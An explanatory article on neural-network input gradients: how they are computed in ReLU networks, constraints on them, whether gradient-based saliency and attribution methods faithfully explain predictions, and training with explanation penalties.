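# Why constraints on a neural network's input gradients matter for explanation, safe control and physical modelling

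## What is an input gradient, and what does it mean to constrain one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes another list as output, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The network's input gradient measures how sensitive one output is to each input. For each pixel, it gives how fast the score for "dog" rises or falls as that pixel becomes slightly brighter. A gradient constraint is a condition on these rates of change. For example, a bank might require that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same.

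Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, name three uses for input gradients: interpreting a network's predictions, encoding safety constraints in control systems, and encoding physical invariants in scientific computing. When a gradient is used to explain a prediction, an error in the gradient leaves the prediction unchanged but can mislead whoever relies on the explanation, such as a doctor who trusts a diagnosis that rests on a smudge in the scan. In control, software may use the gradient to choose an action or to prove the action safe, so an error can lead to a collision. In scientific computing, the error enters the calculation itself. It can bias estimates of forces or make the energy of a simulated system slowly drift, according to Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*. Tao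 and Thakur's evidence is uneven across the three uses, because they worked with real image and language models for explanation but used a function of one variable as a stand-in for both control and science.

### The gradient and the Jacobian

Write a network as N(x; θ), where x is the list of n inputs and θ stands for the weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. For one output Nᵢ, the input gradient at x is the vector of partial derivatives

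∇Nᵢ(x) = (∂Nᵢ/∂x₁, …, ∂Nᵢ/∂xₙ).

Each entry of an output's input gradient is the slope of that output along one input while the other inputs stay fixed. A network with n inputs and m outputs has m such vectors. Stacked as rows, they form the Jacobian J(x), a matrix with m rows and n columns. For a small change d in the input, the output changes by approximately J(x)d. An image classifier that takes 224 × 224 colour pixels and scores 1,000 classes has a Jacobian of about 150 million entries, with different values for each image.

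Training uses a different derivative, the weight gradient. The network's error on fixed example data is measured as a single number called the loss, and the weight gradient is how the loss changes with each weight. Training uses it to choose a small step in the weights that will reduce the loss. The input gradient is taken with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. People confuse the two partly because software computes both by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network's operations. The input gradient is a property of the finished network, whereas the weight gradient has no use once training stops.

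### The gradient of a ReLU network

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, t): it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A two-layer network with one output applies it once:

f(x) = v · ReLU(Wx + b) + c.

Each row of the matrix W, with the matching entry of b, defines one hidden unit. The vector v weights the units' outputs, and c is a constant. A unit is on where its entry of Wx + b is positive and off elsewhere, and the activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then ReLU(Wx + b) equals D(Wx + b). As long as the pattern does not change, D is constant and f is a linear function plus a constant. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of the successive steps, which gives

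∇f(x) = WᵀDv.

Suppose a network with two input variables and two hidden units computes f = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At the point (1, 0.5) both units are on, and the gradient is 3·(2, −1) − 2·(1, 1) = (4, −5). At (0.4, 0.2) only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (6, −3). The line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the second unit switches on or off, separates the two points. f is continuous across this line, but its gradient jumps between (6, −3) and (4, −5).

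Deeper networks follow the same rule, with one more weight matrix and one more on/off matrix in the product for each extra layer. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the inputs sharing a pattern always form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. They also counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks that classify handwritten digits. The count began near half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 regions for a network of 60 units, and changed little during training. Their upper bound on the average count grows with the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. One could list every gradient of such a network if it had two inputs, but the list would be far too long if it had hundreds.

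On the switching line itself, the function has a kink and its gradient is undefined. Software has to return some number there, so it assigns ReLU a slope at zero by convention. Any value from 0 to 1 has a mathematical justification, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), and the usual choice is 0. The computed slope can then depend on how the function is written. ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) + t are the same function, but under this convention the second formula gives a slope of 1 at zero. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) reports slopes of 0, 1 and 1/2 from the TensorFlow software library for three ways of writing ReLU. An input picked at random almost never lands on a kink, but a claim about every input in a region has to cover kinks too, for instance by requiring that the gradients on both sides meet the constraint.

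### Accurate values do not guarantee accurate gradients

Suppose that a network should reproduce a function f(x) of one variable, and that it computes this instead:

g(x) = f(x) + ε·sin(x/ε²).

A sine never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the values of g are wrong by at most ε. Differentiating the added term gives (1/ε)·cos(x/ε²), so the slope is wrong by up to 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the largest error in the value is 0.01 and the largest error in the slope is 100. The ripple then repeats about every 0.0006, so a plot of g would look like a plot of f drawn with a slightly thick line. As ε shrinks, the error in the values approaches zero while the largest error in the slope grows without bound.

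*ARC* (2022), a work on robots that learn by imitation, uses a ripple of this kind to prove that for any differentiable function, any tolerance on the values and any size of slope error, some approximation stays within the tolerance but has a slope error at least that large. This matters because the robot's policy, which maps its measured state to an action, improves by following the slope of a learned function. Other control methods also need accurate gradients. For example, *Function Gradient Approximation with Random Shallow ReLU Networks with Control Applications* (Lamperski and Salapaka, 2024) notes that a network must match both the value and the gradient of a continuous-time value function, which scores how good each state is in the long run.

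The converse does hold. If the gradient is accurate everywhere in a connected, bounded region and the value is right at one input, the values are accurate throughout the region, because the error in the values can grow only as fast as the gradient error allows.

How far trained networks resemble the ripple depends on their curvature, or how fast their slope changes. Ibata and colleagues start from the classical inequality that the square of the gradient error is at most the value error times the curvature error, with each error measured as a root mean square. The ripple reaches this limit exactly. Its value, slope and curvature errors peak at 0.01, 100 and 1,000,000, and 100² = 0.01 × 1,000,000. Ibata and colleagues then fitted 120 physics equations with three families of model, and in 356 of the 360 fits the gradient error came within a factor of two of the limit. Networks trained on values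 by the standard method had over 10% too much curvature on 25 of the equations, and in the worst case 3.31 times the true amount. Training on values therefore gives some accuracy in the gradient, but only to the extent that something also limits the curvature. These results are for smooth functions of a few variables. The inequality requires finite curvature, which a ReLU network does not have at its kinks, so it does not bound the gradient error of a ReLU image classifier.

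Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, which further weakens the link between a network's outputs and its computed gradients. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that, with this rounding, a network can produce almost any chosen outputs while automatic differentiation returns almost any chosen gradients, including zero at every input. The proof constructs these networks deliberately and gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one.

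### The forms a constraint takes

| Form | In symbols | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | ∂f/∂x₁ ≥ 0 | The estimated price of a flat does not fall as its floor area grows. |
| Bound | −2 ≤ ∂f/∂x₁ ≤ 2 | A heating controller changes its power by at most 2 kilowatts per degree of change in the room. |
| Equation | ∂f/∂x₁ = 0.30 | An electricity bill rises by exactly the tariff, 30 cents, for each extra kilowatt-hour. |
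| Inner product with a known vector | ∇f · d ≤ 0 | On a hillside of height f, a path in direction d does not climb. |
| Being the gradient of some scalar | F = ∇V for some V | The slopes on a hillside all come from one height V, so a walk round a loop ends at the height where it began. |

The inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. When d has length 1, ∇f · d is the slope of f in the direction d, so a constraint on it can still let the slopes in other directions vary.

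In the last row, the network's outputs F must be the slopes of a single scalar function. For a smooth F on a region without holes, this is equivalent to the Jacobian being symmetric everywhere, meaning that the slope of output i along input j equals the slope of output j along input i. Tao and Thakur's format is a list of linear inequalities on the entries of the Jacobian at a given input. It can express the first four forms and symmetry at one input, but the last row requires symmetry at every input. Equations with second derivatives, which include many physical laws, do not fit the format.

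A bound on the steepness of a function in every direction at once is a bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For a network with one output, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives two equivalent expressions:

K = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of different inputs = the largest value of ‖∇f(x)‖ over all inputs,

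where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The two-unit network above has four activation patterns, with gradients (0, 0), (6, −3), (4, −5) and (−2, −2). The longest is (6, −3), so K = √45, or about 6.7, and moving the input by a distance of 0.1 cannot change the output by more than about 0.67. Each additional hidden unit can double the number of patterns to check. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing K exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, which means that no known method avoids running times that explode as the network grows. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, found that the difficulty persists for networks whose output is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the input, although finding the lowest point of such a function is comparatively easy.

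### Soft and hard, points and regions

A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss. For the sign constraint on the price of a flat, the penalty could be the average of max(0, −∂f/∂x₁) over a sample of flats, multiplied by a weight and added to the prediction error. Training reduces the total, so the penalty may not reach zero. In one of Tao and Thakur's tests, a network trained with a loss that penalised errors in both the values and the slopes of a target function still had a slope outside the permitted range at 4.3% of the points.

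A hard constraint is guaranteed to hold, either because the network's design makes violations impossible or because the developer alters the weights after training by a method that ensures it, as Tao and Thakur do. The guarantee does not necessarily make the network more accurate. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) imposed hard constraints on networks' outputs, where others had used penalties, a form of soft constraint, and got no better results. A hard constraint is therefore worth using mainly when even a rare violation would do serious harm.

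Even a guarantee may cover only a finite list of inputs rather than a whole region. For example, if the ripple 0.01·sin(10,000x) is added to a function that should be flat, the slope is exactly zero at more than 3,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, but reaches 100 between them. A hard constraint of zero slope at those points would still hold perfectly. This is somewhat less of a problem for ReLU networks, because their gradient is constant within each activation region. A fixed condition on the gradient that holds at one input away from a kink therefore holds throughout the region around it. However, that region may be tiny, and the next one has its own gradient.

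A safety property is a condition that must hold at every input in a stated set, so a single input can refute it. "For every applicant with an income between 0 and 200,000 euros, the credit score does not fall as income rises" is a safety property. One applicant with a negative slope disproves it, while positive slopes for a million applicants prove it only if those applicants are the entire set. "The network classifies 97% of photographs correctly" is not a safety property, because a single mistake does not refute it. The income rule is an example of monotonicity, which Tao and Thakur list with Lipschitz robustness among the gradient properties that researchers in network verification try to establish. A soft constraint cannot establish such a property by itself. A hard constraint at listed inputs does so only if those inputs are the entire set. For an interval of incomes, someone must also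 prove that the condition holds between the listed incomes.

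## Does a gradient explain a network's prediction?

Proving that a gradient meets some condition is useful only if the gradient means what its user thinks it means. People who use gradients for explanation assume that they show which parts of an input led to the output. This is true for a linear model, but a deep network's gradient shows only how the output responds to small changes in the input. Much of the research since 2018 has tried to establish how limited this information is.

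### Why people read gradients as explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the linear model f = 0.5x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is income in thousands of euros and x₂ is the number of missed payments. For every applicant, the gradient equals the model's weights, (0.5, −2), so it explains the model completely. One missed payment lowers the score as much as 4,000 euros of income raises it. But the sizes of the weights depend on the units. If income is measured in tens of thousands of euros, its weight becomes 5, larger than the 2 for missed payments, although the model is the same. Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because all pixels share one unit.

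A geometric argument also applies to classifiers. A network that distinguishes dogs from cats predicts "dog" when the score difference s(x) = z_dog(x) − z_cat(x) is positive, so its decision boundary is where s = 0. Because s doesn't change along the boundary, its gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary and gives the shortest way across. If s = 3 at some image and the gradient there has length 6, the boundary is 3/6 = 0.5 away, provided no ReLU switches on or off in between.

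A saliency map is meant to explain an image classifier's prediction by marking each pixel according to the size of its entry in the gradient of one class score. The map takes little computation, since one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all 150,000 or so numbers in a typical photograph. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) credits the technique to two earlier works. Baehrens and colleagues proposed gradients as explanations of single classification decisions in 2010, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied them to deep image classifiers in 2013. Shah and colleagues also state the assumption behind such maps, that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

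In a ReLU network, the gradient gives the weights of a linear model within the activation region around each image. This makes the assumption look reasonable, but the region may be tiny.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Two smoke detectors feed an alarm whose output is f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), which a single ReLU can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both detectors report smoke, at (1, 1), their sum is 2. This is above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect and the gradient is (0, 0). A saliency map would be blank, suggesting that neither detector affected the alarm, yet the output would fall to 0 if both readings did. This is called saturation, where the function has reached its maximum and its slope at the input no longer reflects the rise that led there.

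Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline x̄ that stands for the absence of any features, often an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the input x. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

For the alarm with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. The gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches 0.5, where the sum hits the ceiling, and (0, 0) after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each input, and multiplying by 1 − 0 gives an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). These attributions always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness, because the terms under the integral sum to the slope of f along the path, and integrating that slope gives the total change.

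A drawback of Integrated Gradients is that its attributions depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), where the alarm is already at its maximum, both detectors receive 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the same dependence in networks that classify handwritten digits. It compares two networks with identical predictions, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other taking the same values shifted to lie between −1 and 0. Their gradients were the same, but Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different attributions because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. The difference disappeared when a black image was the baseline for both networks.

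### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, a popular way of producing heat maps for image classifiers, uses a different gradient. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Let Aᵏ be feature map number k in the last convolutional layer, Z the number of places in it, and S the class score. Grad-CAM computes

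wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and heat map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

The weight wₖ is the average slope of the class score with respect to the values in feature map k. Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.5·4 − 0.2·1 = 1.8. Where their values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which the ReLU changes to 0. The heat map therefore shows only the places where the weighted sum favours the class.

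Grad-CAM uses slopes with respect to numbers inside the network, not pixels, so a constraint on the input gradient does not directly constrain a Grad-CAM map. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, write that such maps seem good at locating the object in a picture, but that this does not necessarily explain why the network gave its answer.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

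An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. After each stage they compared the new map with the original by eye and by rank correlation, which is near 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. They ran the same test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those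 of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps are crisp and attractive, but they did not change even when every weight in the network was random. In the label test, its maps changed somewhat but still marked parts of the digit that a viewer would find plausible.

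Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still recognisable, and the correlation between the original and new attributions stayed well above zero when their signs were ignored. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports a rank correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network as soon as the last layer is random. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with black as the baseline, the attribution of every background pixel is zero whatever the network does, so the digit shows through even if the gradient is noise.

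Convolution can also produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 pixel filter, whose gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform patch of sky, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge their states differ, so the gradient changes and the edge appears on the map, even if the network is untrained.

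It is less certain whether these tests can rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. In a photograph of a single bird, by contrast, a map that reflects the network's computation and a map that traces outlines may both highlight the bird.

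The tests can rule out a method as an account of what the network learned, but passing them does not show that the pixels the method marks are the ones the network uses. A map that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula involving the weights could also pass, because it would change when the weights did.

### Do large gradients mark the features that matter?

Shah and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a network, ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients, and made two new sets of images. One set kept the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, and the other kept the same share from the bottom. They set all other pixels to zero. They then trained a new network on each set and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the difference should be positive. A random ranking gives zero on average.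 Retraining is necessary because a network trained only on whole images may fail on mostly blank ones for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

The experiments compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images slightly altered to cause mistakes, and averaged five runs for each setting.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
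| House numbers (SVHN) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and larger |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet50, a deep convolutional network | Negative when keeping under 40% of pixels | Mostly positive |
| Photographs in ten broad classes (ImageNet-10) | ResNet18, a shallower relative | Negative when keeping under 40% of pixels | Mostly positive |

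The negative results are striking because the pixels with the smallest gradients carried more usable information than those with the largest. But a newly trained network may use different pixels from the original, so the test measures how much information the pixels contain and only indirectly what the original network relied on. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that, for real images, nobody knows for certain which pixels should matter.

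Shah and colleagues built a set of images called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the digit alone decided the class. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage, in which the gradients for one image also highlight places where the digit appears in other images.

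A smaller case shows the cause. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five coordinates always equals the label, and its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for every input, whichever coordinate holds the label. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on such data. The networks classified every test input correctly, and their gradients had the same size on all of the first five coordinates. For data of this type, they proved that, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin can have a gradient of equal size on every block of coordinates that holds the label in some input, and zero on the rest.

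These gradients are correct, because raising any of the five coordinates would raise the sum. But the fact that the output would respond to a change in a coordinate does not mean the output came from that coordinate. In adversarially trained networks of the same design, the gradients marked only the coordinate that held the label. Adversarial training makes the networks resist small changes, so it penalizes responding to the four empty coordinates. Shah and colleagues leave open how it suppresses the leakage in larger networks.

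### Class scores and probabilities

A more basic objection concerns which output to differentiate. Most classifiers compute a score z_c for each class c and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Many explanation methods, including that of Simonyan and colleagues, use the gradients of class scores. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. But the gradient of each score becomes ∇z_c + ∇g, and g can be any function. If g is 100 times the brightness of the pixel in the top left corner, a saliency map of any class score will mark that corner, although the corner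 has no additional influence on any prediction.

The reply is to differentiate the probabilities instead. By the chain rule,

∇p_c = p_c(∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ).

Adding ∇g to every score gradient has no net effect, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so ∇g is added once in the first term and subtracted once in the second. Lerma and Lucas showed this on a standard photograph classifier by adding such a term to all its scores. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores moved to the upper left corner for both "football" and "dog", while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

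Probability gradients almost vanish when the network is confident. With two classes, ∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)∇(z₁ − z₂), and the factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 when the network is undecided but about 0.0001 when it is 99.99% sure. Srinivas and Fleuret make this point about the gradient of the loss, which is also unaffected by g, and warn that noise from training can then obscure it. The difference z₁ − z₂ avoids both problems, because the added function g cancels out and the difference does not flatten as the network grows more confident. Its gradient is also at right angles to the decision boundary. It explains a choice between two classes, so with a thousand classes the user has to decide which alternative to ask about.

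The ripple described earlier is a problem for every choice of output, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that it can also distort the gradient of the loss.

The gradients of class scores could be arbitrary, but in ordinary networks they look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a class score behaves like the log-probability of the image within that class, up to a constant. The gradient of the "dog" score would then show what makes the picture a more typical dog, not why the network chose "dog" over "cat". The researchers tested this by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made the scores more or less like log-probabilities. They also trained a network with a soft constraint, a penalty on the length of the gradient. Its accuracy was 76.60%, compared with 78.01% for the unpenalised network.

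They tested the gradients by replacing the pixels with the smallest entries with the average colour and measuring how much accuracy remained. The network with the gradient penalty and the one trained for greater resemblance did best, and the one trained for less resemblance did worst. The gradients of the two better networks were also better than the unpenalised network's own gradients at identifying which pixels it could do without. This is evidence against treating success in such a test as proof of a faithful explanation. A gradient from network A contains no information about how network B in particular works, so its success on B must come from something the two share, most likely the location of the object in the picture.

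### Smoother maps and what they cost

Raw gradient maps of ReLU networks are grainy. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image to make them smoother, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid has a similar effect. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat each smoothed map as the exact gradient of some smoother substitute network, and ask how far the substitute is from the original. They define the explanation gap as

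G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

where f is the network, f̃ is the substitute and the integral runs over the data. The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap from a simpler quantity. They measure the graininess of a map by its expected frequency, the average rate at which it varies across the picture, and take the difference in graininess between the smoothed map and the plain gradient.

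For a small convolutional network on ten ImageNet classes, the plain gradient had a graininess score of 0.390, which is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104 from the plain gradient, and Grad-CAM did about the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues then trained the network with a smooth version of ReLU, (1/β)ln(1 + exp(βt)) with β = 0.9. The new network's plain gradient scored 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad's score on the original network, and adding SmoothGrad made little difference. In larger networks trained on all of ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the methods tested.

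A developer who wants simple maps can build a smoother network instead of smoothing the maps afterwards. However, the gap is weak evidence of whether the explanation is right. It is zero for the plain gradient by definition, so using it to judge explanations assumes that the gradient is a good one, which is the assumption Shah and colleagues tested. The estimate also ignores position, because shifting or rotating a map leaves its graininess unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that a map highlighting the wrong corner of the picture can have the same gap as one highlighting the correct corner.

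### Attributions that must add up

Because of saturation and similar problems, many practitioners prefer Integrated Gradients or SHAP to the plain gradient. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that both methods are worse than the gradient for some questions. Its theorems cover every method that is complete, in the sense above, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the plain gradient is not complete.

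The difficulty appears even with a single feature, x. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input be x = 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 with slope 3 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1 to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution to x is 1 in both. Yet raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and, if B's last slope continues, decreases B's. An applicant therefore couldn't learn from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

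Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a statistical test in their general theorem. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". The user correctly recognises the first with probability a and the second with probability b, each in the worst case over all models that fit the description. They prove that a + b ≤ 1, so the user cannot be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, they construct a model that has both, by bending the function somewhere between the input and the baseline. This requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such bends, so the theorem applies to ReLU networks of moderate size but not to linear models.

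Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that attributions also fail outside worst cases. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, they prove that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also ran experiments on eight standard data sets. For each one, they trained ten networks, took 20 examples, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried, including the gradient, was comparable to guessing. The image test treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel seldom affects the prediction much.

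*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions if these contain one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. The smoke alarm has a similar problem. Giving each detector a score of 0.5 suggests that removing one would halve the output, but the output would stay at 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on many altered inputs to find out.

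### Language models

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient is taken with respect to those numbers. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. Someone can make a photograph slightly brighter, but a writer cannot change the word "not" slightly, so it is harder to relate a gradient to a possible edit in text than in an image.

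In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about pictures. They call gradients through the image-processing part an unreliable guide to causes, because the answer depends on how the picture and the text interact. Instead, they hide different combinations of image regions, run the model on each, and keep the small set of regions that best supports the answer. Applying a single such mask corrected 94.44% of the wrong answers in their test set for Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, two open models with 3 and 7 billion weights. These results support the search method but don't show how well gradients would have done. The search needs many runs of the model for each answer, while a gradient needs one forward and one backward pass.

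### What a gradient does establish

The gradient can completely settle whether a model is sensitive to small changes in one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues fix a threshold ε and compare two kinds of model. When the feature moves by up to δ, the output changes by at most εδ/2 in the first kind and by more than εδ in the second. If δ is small enough, the gradient tells the two apart without error. Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on this task, however small δ is, because they still depend on a baseline that may be far away.

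How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the network. The two-unit network of the previous section, f = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has the gradient (4, −5) at the point (1, 0.5). The nearest line on which a unit switches is about 0.35 away, and the gradient predicts the output exactly up to that distance. For example, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises f from 3.5 to 3.9, as the slope of 4 implies. For a move to (0.4, 0.2), which crosses the line, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.9, but the actual fall is 1.7. In a large image network, the nearest switch may be so close that the prediction is exact only for changes too faint to see.

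A constraint on the gradient also covers only small changes to the input. If a developer forces the gradient to be zero on the background of an animal photograph, sufficiently faint changes to that background will have little or no effect on the network's output. The network may still give a different answer when the same animal appears against a different background.

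## Does correcting a network's explanations correct its behaviour?

A developer who sees from a saliency map that a network relies on the background of a photograph can add a penalty to the training loss that shrinks the gradient there. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, making them match expert knowledge should make the behaviour match it too. Explanations of deep networks are not always faithful, and in later experiments the penalty sometimes changed behaviour a great deal and sometimes mostly changed the saliency map.

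### Two features that always agree

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) repeats a story about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by pointing them out from a motorway bridge. An old red Beetle drives past and the boy calls it a sports car, because all the sports cars he had seen were red.

Let x₁ be 1 for a car with a sporty shape and −1 for any other, and let x₂ be 1 for a red car and −1 for any other. In the training examples, the two features always agree and equal the correct label, so a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits every example exactly as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) therefore fit equally well, and the last of these are the boy's rule. The Beetle is red but not sporty, so its input is (−1, 1). For this input, the weights (1, 0) give the correct answer, −1, while (0.5, 0.5) give 0, which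 favours neither label, and (0, 1) give 1, which is wrong.

The gradient of f is (w₁, w₂). A penalty λ₁w₂² on the gradient along colour is zero only when w₂ = 0, so it selects (1, 0). Weight decay, the usual penalty λ₂(w₁² + w₂²) on large weights, selects (0.5, 0.5) because 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1 + 0. With both penalties, the best exact fit has w₂ = λ₂/(λ₁ + 2λ₂). If λ₁ is eight times λ₂, then w₂ = 0.1 and the output for the Beetle is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Colour still affects the output slightly because the constraint is soft, but the output has the correct sign.

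A single labelled photograph of a red Beetle would have had the same effect as the gradient penalty. It adds the equation −w₁ + w₂ = −1, which leaves (1, 0) as the only exact fit. The penalty is useful when the developer knows that colour is irrelevant but has no such photograph.

### The expert's mask

Ross and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. An expert provides a mask A, in which Aₙd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to training example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

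L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where pₙₖ is the predicted probability that example n belongs to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The part before λ₁ is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct classes receive high probabilities. The part with λ₁ takes the slope of the summed log-probabilities along each feature, keeps only the slopes that the mask marks, and squares them. The part with λ₂ is weight decay. A mask of zeros leaves ordinary training unchanged. A mask of ones shrinks every gradient, which Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 can improve accuracy on new data.

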